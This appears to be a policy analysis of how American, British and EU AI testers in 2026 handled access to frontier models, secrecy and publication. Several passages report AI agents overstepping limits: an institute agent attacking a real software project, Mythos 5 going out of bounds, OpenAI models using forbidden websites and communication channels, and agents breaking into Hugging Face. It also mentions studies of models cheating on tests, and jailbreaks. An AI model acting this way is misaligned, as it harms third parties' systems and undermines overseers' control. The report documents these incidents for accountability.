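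There is no public evidence that the companies had the centre silenced, though they had the most to lose from an embarrassing report. OpenAI was lobbying for the centre at the time. In a policy blueprint published a week before the Journal's story, it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. According to the Journal's sources, companies including OpenAI had also talked to officials about preserving the centre's power.

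OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer the scientists at the Commerce Department's centre to national security officials. Its staff had worked with the centre for two years and knew what to expect. National security officials were less familiar, and they might decide that a model was too risky and delay its release.

OpenAI's support for the centre also doesn't show that it supports publication, since a company could want a well-funded government tester that reports flaws only to the company. The press accounts of the blueprint mention money and responsibilities, but not public reports. The blueprint came out before the halt was public knowledge, so OpenAI can't have written it as a protest against the halt. OpenAI did publish the centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which suggests it can tolerate some publicity, at least once it has fixed the problem.

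The other developers' views on the halt are not public. Some of the president's advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, shared a common industry worry that too much testing would slow down new models. But Sacks objected to release delays, whichever office ran the tests, and not to the publishing of reports.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had still not released the text. This is a bigger gap than the missing announcement of May, because the framework presumably sets out what developers should provide and what the government will do with the results. Any developer asked to follow the framework must have seen at least part of it. Outsiders cannot find out whether it lets the centre publish or, if so, whether a company can object.

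If the framework was the main thing the executive order required, most of the work of carrying out the order was over by September, which would also weaken the reason given for the halt. Yet in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, although the two reports on Chinese models had come out in the summer. Either the administration thought the order needed more work, or the pause had become the normal arrangement.

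Critics had sued federal agencies by early September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* (Hale, 2026) reports the lawsuit and criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, an American non-profit. The headline also raises the possibility that officials are using the framework to conceal corruption, but secrecy alone is not evidence of that. The administration could address most of the suspicion by publishing the framework with any sensitive technical details removed.

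### Questions from Congress and another resignation

In a letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for removing two directors, deleting the May announcement and blocking the centre's reports. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would manage the risks from Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September. Lutnick does not appear to have replied in public.

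In one question, Khanna referred to the White House having "abruptly ousted" both directors, which went further than the evidence. Earlier in the same letter, he had written that Fall resigned. Fall left on 20 July after about three months, and NDTV reported that the administration had not disclosed why. After the resignation, an unnamed department official gave the official explanation that everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). When the department introduced him in April, its statement said he "brings the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead in evaluating models (Financial Express, *Who is Chris Fall?*). A department might praise a temporary director in the same way, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but the official explanation would be more convincing if someone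 had given it in April.

Fall had also taken part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access to its blocked models. No evidence links the talks to his departure. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, replaced him temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

Some members of Congress want to change the law. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing duties into law and let it receive up to $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million. A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or let it decline, but it might not have prevented the halt in publishing. Transformer does not mention a duty to publish, and without one an administration could legally keep every result secret.

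### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The report does not say which office or whether staff had to submit findings for approval. The discussions were still going on, so the arrangement may not have been settled. CNA had reported in October that officials from the centre would move to the White House. That sounds like a more formal change, but it may be an earlier description of the same plan.

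Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither of the former officials appears to have said that anyone had changed a finding.

The centre was already less independent than the phrase "independent division of the Commerce Department" suggests. It had always answered to a member of the president's cabinet, and in 2025 Lutnick had turned its cautious findings on DeepSeek into a claim of American dominance. Reporting to the White House would leave fewer people between a test result and the president's closest advisers.

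That could be an advantage. In June, people with access to the president decided what to do about Anthropic's models, and the centre's tests seem to have made little difference. A centre with direct access to the White House might at least get its evidence to the people deciding. Some people suggested to the Associated Press that it might also get more money.

The British experience suggests that evaluators can work close to the head of government and still publish criticism. The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 and published its incident report and its criticism of GPT-6 Astra in the following months. But Andy Burnham wanted the institute's warnings to be public, whereas Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. American officials who worked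 closely with Trump's staff would know that a frank report on a dangerous American model would contradict him.

The force named in that headline reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump announced it on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it with three other senior officials. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official showed that the administration treats model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy. He thought this pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It sent a statement that covered the new force, continued American leadership, and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

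The centre does not appear to have announced since then that it will resume publishing model assessments. A report on a named American model, particularly one with bad results, would be much better evidence that it had resumed than another report on a Chinese model, since two of those came out during the halt.

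## Models withheld from the UK institute in September 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The UK institute had tested both models before their release. The ban was an export control, a type of rule normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and the administration withdrew it less than three weeks later. But foreign testers now knew that the US government could block their access to a model even if its developer wanted to provide it. In September the institute did not get access to a new Anthropic model, and the press reported a White House request that could delay its access to other models.

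### The June export controls

The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from Chatham House, a British international affairs think tank. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the next day, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

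The administration acted because of a jailbreak. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in three phone calls that the jailbreak did not let people use the model without its guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports both accounts.

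The government then backed down in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, as Euronews reported the next day in *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still working with the government on giving international partners access to Mythos 5.

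Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept a preview version of Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Nobody appears to have said publicly whether the UK institute lost access too. The institute was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when one of its agents began attacking a real software project. ENISA did not get that model until September.

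On 16 June, four days into the ban, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. The minister then described Britain's £1.6 billion investment in its own AI, and did not criticise the US government in this opening answer. The next speaker was less restrained, and said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

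In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source and called this the first such request before a launch. The institute's jailbreaks still appeared in OpenAI's system card two weeks later, so the request evidently did not exclude British testers entirely. The order to Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department instead, and a report carried by the American television station KEYT described confusion among AI companies about which agency was directing AI regulation.

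Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. A more specific problem with the June ban was that Washington imposed it because of a jailbreak, and the UK institute is unusually good at finding jailbreaks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues more generally in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find such flaws. But every extra tester is another place from which a dangerous model could leak or misbehave, and the institute's own accident in July showed that this risk was real.

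### What South Korea's institute chief said

Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told the news service MLex on 13 July that the restrictions had caused unease among the leading national institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul had called for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington did anything similar again. Kim was also concerned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

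Kim's comments are franker than anything a named official of the UK institute appears to have said about the restrictions. He spoke under his own name and identified another government's policy as the problem. But he was partly relaying other delegates' views, and they had asked for information rather than guaranteed access to models. He also spoke two weeks after the ban had ended, and he may have had less early access to lose than the British did. Because he was criticising governments, his comments are not evidence that South Korean officials are freer to criticise developers.

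### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes the two vetting schemes through which users could apply, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists. Anthropic said it had developed the scheme for life scientists with the US government.

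About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received the model before its release. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling, has the most detail on what British officials were saying privately. An unnamed government source said that national security officials feared the institute would no longer get the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation. In August, before Mythos 5.1 came out, the Financial Times had reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

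Jones called it the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That can be true only of the period since early access became routine, because in April 2024, according to Politico, Anthropic had not yet let the institute test anything before release.

The basic facts don't depend on the unnamed sources, because Anthropic announced that only American organisations had the model, and the institute's director later acknowledged that his staff did not. The reason Anthropic withheld the model remains unconfirmed. The company declined to comment to the Financial Times, and ITPro, which published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, could not get an explanation from it either.

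The EU was in the same position and was more open about it. On 10 September, a European Commission spokesperson said on the record that ENISA had received Mythos 5 but would not have Mythos 5.1. The Bloomberg report, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Its source for the UK institute's exclusion is an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

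A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Both claims were true, but the spokesperson did not explain what had happened with Mythos 5.1 or say whether the institute had asked for it.

### The letters between Byrne and de Zoete

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, was already annoyed with the institute for another reason. On 7 September, the day he also wrote to ministers about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic, he complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the committee could not get a meeting it had requested in July. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the request "went unconfirmed until this week" and that the institute then offered a date when Parliament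 would be in recess for the party conferences.

Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He wanted a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The delay mattered because the committee wanted the institute's evidence before it finished its inquiry into AI and the workforce. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026) records that Narayan and two other ministers appeared on 8 July at what Byrne called the final panel.

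The delay may have an innocent explanation, since the institute moved to the Cabinet Office that July and spent much of August dealing with its test incident. Byrne's letter does not mention Anthropic or Mythos 5.1, so it is not evidence that the institute was avoiding questions about a developer. But the institute had said publicly that it was in close touch with the companies while a parliamentary committee waited almost two months for an answer about a meeting.

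De Zoete also wrote to Byrne that month, and this letter does discuss Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether Byrne had asked about the model separately or de Zoete raised it himself. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute was "in daily conversation" with industry partners, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers.

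The first statement is an accurate and rather clever admission that the institute had missed out on a model. It places Britain among all the countries that missed out, which makes a special quarrel with Anthropic seem less likely. It also relies entirely on what Anthropic had already announced. The published quotations contain no reason for the exclusion, no complaint about it and no mention of the US government. De Zoete was writing to a select committee, where officials speak for their ministers, so the caution may not have been his own.

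He also defended the institute's position more generally, writing that it still had access before release to some of the world's most capable models and that its relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes this phrase. He seems to be arguing that the institute can follow AI progress without testing every model. That is reasonable for hacking ability, since Astra and Mythos 5.1 came out within two days of each other and governments can roughly infer from a test of one what the other might do. The argument is much weaker for safeguards and misbehaviour, which vary between companies. Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and no test of Astra could have shown whether Anthropic had fixed that in Mythos 5.1.

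"Some of the world's most capable models" is also a narrower claim than the institute could have made in the spring, though a hurried reader might miss the word "some".

### The White House asks to test first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The companies had announced several models two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's two sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom some officials had blamed for stopping the US centre from publishing.

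The senior official said that the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official justified this by saying that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Including that official, three people in or close to two governments supported the account, which is fairly good evidence that some request existed. But none of them was named, and nobody published the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek retelling that also says the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the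 best-resourced government testers in the world and annoying Trump's White House.

Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. ITPro wrote that the institute "won't be granted access", and Business Standard reported in its headline that Trump had told the companies to withhold models. The sources described a request to wait for an American review. Depending on its length, the wait could be a nuisance or rule out testing before release altogether, but Politico's sources apparently did not say how long a review would take. The request had no known legal force, but after June both companies knew that the administration had compulsory powers and was prepared to use them.

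If the request covered models already on sale, the institute could still test the public versions like any other customer. It would have lost the chance to find flaws before release, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards.

The British government's public position hardly changed after the Politico report, but its later statement left out an earlier promise. On 9 September the Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the UK "will continue to test the most advanced models". After the report, a spokesperson for the institute told ITPro only that Britain would keep working with Washington and others "on the testing of advanced AI". Both statements included the sentence that no country could tackle the risks alone. The later wording committed the government to less, though the spokesperson may simply have been answering a question about Washington.

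The unnamed British officials had spoken of alarm and a possible trend, while named officials and official spokespeople spoke of close cooperation. This difference is partly normal for governments, but Burnham also had reason to be tactful that week. He was at the United Nations in New York, promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for the institute, and had a meeting with Trump.

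### What access came back

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models" and named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Narayan did not mention Mythos 5.1, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any other model.

He was more candid than de Zoete had been about Britain's weak position. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also credited "the conversations we've had" for his confidence that the institute would be able to test the latest models. That suggests the government had negotiated something, presumably with Washington as well as the companies. It also seems inconsistent with the earlier assurances, since a government that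 had lost nothing would have had little to negotiate.

The institute's access to OpenAI's models is easier to confirm, because it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. Access to new models had resumed at least in part by mid-October. It is still unclear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1, the only model known to have been withheld, because neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have announced it.

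### Was it retaliation?

It is natural to suspect retaliation because of the timing. In the six weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the institute published its study of cheating, which included two Anthropic models, and its report on the July incident, which was mostly about Mythos 5.

Most of the other evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing the institute for its criticism. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, including ENISA, which had published no comparable criticism. Punishing the institute would hardly have required excluding everyone else, though a general rule could have hidden that motive. Anthropic had thanked the institute after the July incident and was still cooperating with it in October. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic also promised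 "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. A company trying to avoid outside criticism would be unlikely to make that promise.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it provided GPT-6 Astra even though the institute had also criticized its models for cheating and weak safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI's model had played a much smaller part in the July incident. But OpenAI provided another model after the institute's report on Astra's simulated attacks, which was at least as unflattering.

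The White House request can't have been a response to the published Astra report either, because Politico described the request four days before the institute published the report. Officials might have known about the findings earlier, and OpenAI had included some early results in its system card. Still, there is no evidence that anyone in Washington tried to protect OpenAI from British criticism.

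A more respectable possible reason is that the July incident led Anthropic to distrust the institute's test environment. This would explain caution about Mythos 5.1 better than hurt feelings would, since the institute did not announce its tighter controls until a month after the model came out. But it does not explain why organisations with no part in the incident were also excluded, and Anthropic does not appear to have given it as a reason.

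### American policy and commercial caution

US policy is the best-supported explanation. The administration had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's previous models, and Anthropic wrote in September that it was coordinating with the government on who could have the next one. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argued in July that Gold Eagle, the government's programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, was turning a voluntary request for early access into something closer to a requirement. The senior official's remark about a policy for every new frontier model also fits the explanation well.

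The public evidence does not establish that the White House asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 before 1 September. Mint assumed that the request came first when it wrote that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far". The British officials who spoke to the Financial Times only suspected that there had been a request.

Astra also fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, so a policy of American testing first should have covered it, yet the institute tested it before its release on 3 September. The US government may already have finished testing Astra, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official claimed. Bloomberg called the request a "change of US policy", which contradicts the official's account. Outsiders cannot check the rules because the administration's testing framework is secret. Even some companies had not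 seen it, and Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about.

Commercial caution helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI behaved differently. Anthropic was valued at nearly $1 trillion and was preparing to go public within weeks. In June a government order had taken its best models off the market, and the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk. Another dispute with the US government would have been very expensive. Anthropic had good reason to keep Mythos 5.1 inside the United States until officials were comfortable, whether or not anyone had formally asked it to. OpenAI had received a request about GPT-5.6, but none of its models had been banned, so it may have felt freer to share Astra.

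The most plausible account combines the two: American officials wanted control over foreign access, and Anthropic, after what happened in June, was unwilling to test how serious they were. This could be wrong, and a dated copy of the request would help a great deal in checking it. Evidence that Anthropic later gave Mythos 5.1 to other foreign testers while still refusing the institute would make retaliation much more likely.

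On this evidence, the institute does not seem to have lost access in September because of its criticism, but this does not show that criticism could never have that effect. The institute had criticised what models did, but not their makers' decisions to release them, and nobody knows how OpenAI or Anthropic would have reacted to harsher criticism. If the decision depended on the US government, though, going easier on Anthropic would probably not have got the institute access to Mythos 5.1 either.

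## The EU AI Office, and whether legal powers make for franker comment

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in September 2026, no British law could have made the company hand it over. The EU AI Office has much stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, and the European Commission, of which it is part, can fine a developer that refuses. If testers keep quiet because they fear losing access, the AI Office's officials should be the frankest, but so far they have said less about individual models than the British have, and the Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named model.

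### What the AI Office can demand

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, as the news site Arab48 explains. They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. So the AI Office should learn about some models well before the public does.

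The Commission's online edition of the act sets out three powers over these companies:

- It can request documents and information (*Article 91*).
- If that information is not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if there may be a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can use outside experts and demand access, including to source code (*Article 92*).
- It can ask a developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (*Article 93*).

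All three are backed by the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access. This seems to be a mistake, because *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu applies the 3% maximum to both.

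The act barely defines access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. The Commission can request a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The UK institute wanted the same protection in 2024 but could only ask for it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach of the act and a risk of serious damage.

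These powers have limits. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that AI companies were organising themselves to take advantage of differences between legal systems. The act makes this harder by covering any model placed on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations at release, so Anthropic might have argued that the act did not apply to it yet. If the US government forbade a developer to export a model while the EU demanded access, the developer would have to break one of the laws or try to persuade one side to back down.

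### What officials have to keep quiet

The AI Act requires everyone who enforces it to keep certain information confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* mentions trade secrets, national security, the effective implementation of the act and the integrity of legal proceedings. The Commission can therefore stay silent to protect its own case as well as a company's secrets. Article 339 of the EU's main treaty also forbids officials, even after they leave, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies. The July regulation applies the same article to outside experts.

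The EU's staff rules give individuals a little more freedom to publish than the British ones. An official who wants to publish something about the EU's work must tell their institution first. The institution then has 30 working days to object, and can do so only if it shows that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. Officials are still bound by professional secrecy, which would probably cover most of what an evaluator learned from a developer.

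Fairness also gives Commission officials a reason to stay silent. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If an official publicly called the company guilty before that reply, the company's lawyers could argue that the Commission had already made up its mind. This is less of a risk for a British evaluator, because the UK institute cannot fine anyone.

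The July regulation limits what companies can keep secret. Once formal proceedings are open, the Commission can make a company justify its claims of confidentiality document by document, supply a redacted version and describe each redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose information that is confidential if there is "an overriding interest". The company then has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission can set a disclosure date at least one more week away. But neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the AI Office to publish its evaluations.

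The Commission speaks mainly through press briefings and its commissioners. In the episodes below, the speakers whom press reports identify are all either spokespeople or Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and none of them tests models.

### Meta, xAI and the code of practice

The first public disagreement came a year before the enforcement powers took effect. On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that developers could follow to show they were complying with the act. It had three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it.

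Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that parts of the code went far beyond the act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright rules.

The Commission's response was polite and legalistic. A spokesperson said that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance in some other way and might face more scrutiny. The Commission's list of signatories included a similar note about the two chapters xAI had not signed. These statements largely repeated the Commission's guidelines, which Christoph summarises as promising more trust to companies that signed and more frequent and detailed requests for information to those that did not.

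The Commission was willing to name a company and explain the legal consequences of its choice. This was easy because both companies had announced their decisions themselves and neither statement relied on confidential information. In its response, the Commission did not assess whether Meta's models were more dangerous than those of companies that signed.

### OpenAI offers access and Anthropic does not

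The Commission made its most revealing comment on named developers in May 2026, when it still had no power to compel them. OpenAI had offered it access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed "OpenAI's transparency" at a press briefing and said talks would continue that week.

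Regnier then compared OpenAI, which he said was "proactively offering" access, with Anthropic, which had not given the Commission access to Mythos. He said the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and had "good exchanges", but could not yet speculate about whether it would get access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, Regnier did not answer, and said only that an outcome like the one with OpenAI would be ideal. He was also vague about how the Commission would keep a model secure and which of its departments would receive it.

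No named British official seems to have compared two partners' cooperation so directly. The compliment to one company put gentle pressure on the other, which was about all the Commission could do at the time. The compliment also suggests a problem with voluntary access, because a developer can earn public praise from a future regulator just by offering access, before anyone has tested the model. Regnier avoided the important question of whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. If it never had, the contrast with OpenAI would have been rather unfair to Anthropic.

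ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, a month after the Commission gained its powers, but there is no evidence that those powers were the reason. The talks had started long before, ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Anthropic had spent the summer trying to get American restrictions on the model relaxed.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. On 26 August, Euractiv published an interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen confirmed that the first requests for information had gone out that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the act, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must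 be wrong for the first batch, since Virkkunen had already confirmed it by then.

She described two groups of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they were complying with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored use after release. Some reports merged the two groups. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), for example, quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety, security and training. It is unclear how many companies had to answer the detailed safety questions.

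It is also slightly unclear how binding the first requests were. According to Mätzler, each was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, but adds that companies need not answer "simple" requests about AI systems, which the act treats separately from models. Euractiv reports that developers must reply, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not answering. A developer could probably delay a little without being fined.

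Virkkunen would not say which companies had received the requests. She said the safety questions had not gone to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received requests.

A Commission spokesperson was blunter in September. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, paraphrases the spokesperson as saying it was high time developers put their affairs in order and got their most advanced models under control. Officials also gave examples of OpenAI models using websites and ways of communicating that internal rules forbade. But the Commission would not discuss specific model versions or their availability in Europe. It said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic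 and OpenAI about them.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about a Euronews report. The post also reports that the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. This would be a significant criticism, but the post does not attribute it to a named official. The remarks it quotes from Virkkunen mention neither company, only that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps.

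She listed the same topics in Dublin as she had in August, so Euronews was probably describing the same requests, which were broader than the two incidents. Euronews also reported that legal experts disagreed about whether the act applied to the incidents. That could explain some of the Commission's caution, since it would be embarrassing to accuse a company of breaking a law that turned out not to cover what it had done.

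By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 pointed out that a request for information does not mean a company has broken the rules. This is another good reason not to publish a list of recipients, because many readers would suspect the companies on it of wrongdoing.

### Does compulsory access free a tester to speak?

The argument for compulsory access is that if the law guarantees access, a developer cannot punish criticism by withholding its next model, so the tester can publish what it finds.

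The Commission's behaviour gives this argument some support. In May, when it needed voluntary help, a spokesperson praised OpenAI for offering it. By September the Commission could issue demands, and a spokesperson told the industry to get its models under control. But the September statement came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins of its own, and those incidents might have made a body without legal powers just as stern.

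The Commission also became more guarded about individual companies, at least at first. In May, Regnier named two companies and compared their willingness to cooperate. In August, Virkkunen would not name the companies that had received questions. She reportedly identified two of them in October, but she criticised neither in her quoted remarks.

That is roughly what sceptics of compulsory access would expect. An enforcer has to be fair to a company it may fine. The July regulation gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for documents or model access restarts that period, usually up to a limit of ten years. An official who wants to avoid prejudging a case may therefore have to be careful what they say about a developer for most of a decade, which is longer than the model will be in use.

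A case can also end without a finding that outsiders could learn from. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies settle investigations without a formal finding of infringement. A binding commitment may be the quickest way to make a model safer, but the public might never find out how bad the problem was.

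The other reply is that companies tell an enforcer less. In 2025, OpenAI shared prototype safeguards and internal policies with the UK institute and met with it roughly weekly. An engineer might mention a half-understood weakness in such a meeting to get help, but the same remark to the AI Office could become evidence against the company. The company's lawyers would want to check every answer, particularly since the Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading information. Mätzler writes that supervision was "very cooperative" before August. Only part of his article covers what has changed since, so it is not evidence that companies have already become more guarded.

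However, the Commission can demand things companies might never volunteer, including weights and employee-level access. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the act. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which should help with information a company would rather withhold. Compulsion works best when officials know what to ask for, so it is much less effective at drawing out doubts that only the developer's engineers have, and these may be the most useful thing an evaluator can hear.

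The British and American cases suggest that access only partly explains what testers publish. The UK institute depends on permission for access, but it still criticised GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The US centre was much harsher about DeepSeek, whose models it could download, but it also had instructions to publish on Chinese AI. The centre was later ordered to stop publishing. That order does not seem to have changed its access to models, so a legal right of access would not have helped.

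The argument for compulsory access therefore seems right about the threat from developers but too optimistic about everything else that keeps a tester quiet. It would be much more convincing for a body that had guaranteed access, a duty to publish and no power to fine. The AI Office may also have little to say yet. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, only this summer (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The first full evaluation of a model will test the argument much better than four months of press briefings.

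### A right to publish

Access agreements could give testers a right to publish, which would help them even without enforcement powers. The developer would have a fixed period to review a draft and could object only to factual errors and genuine secrets. If the period ended without agreement, the tester could still publish.

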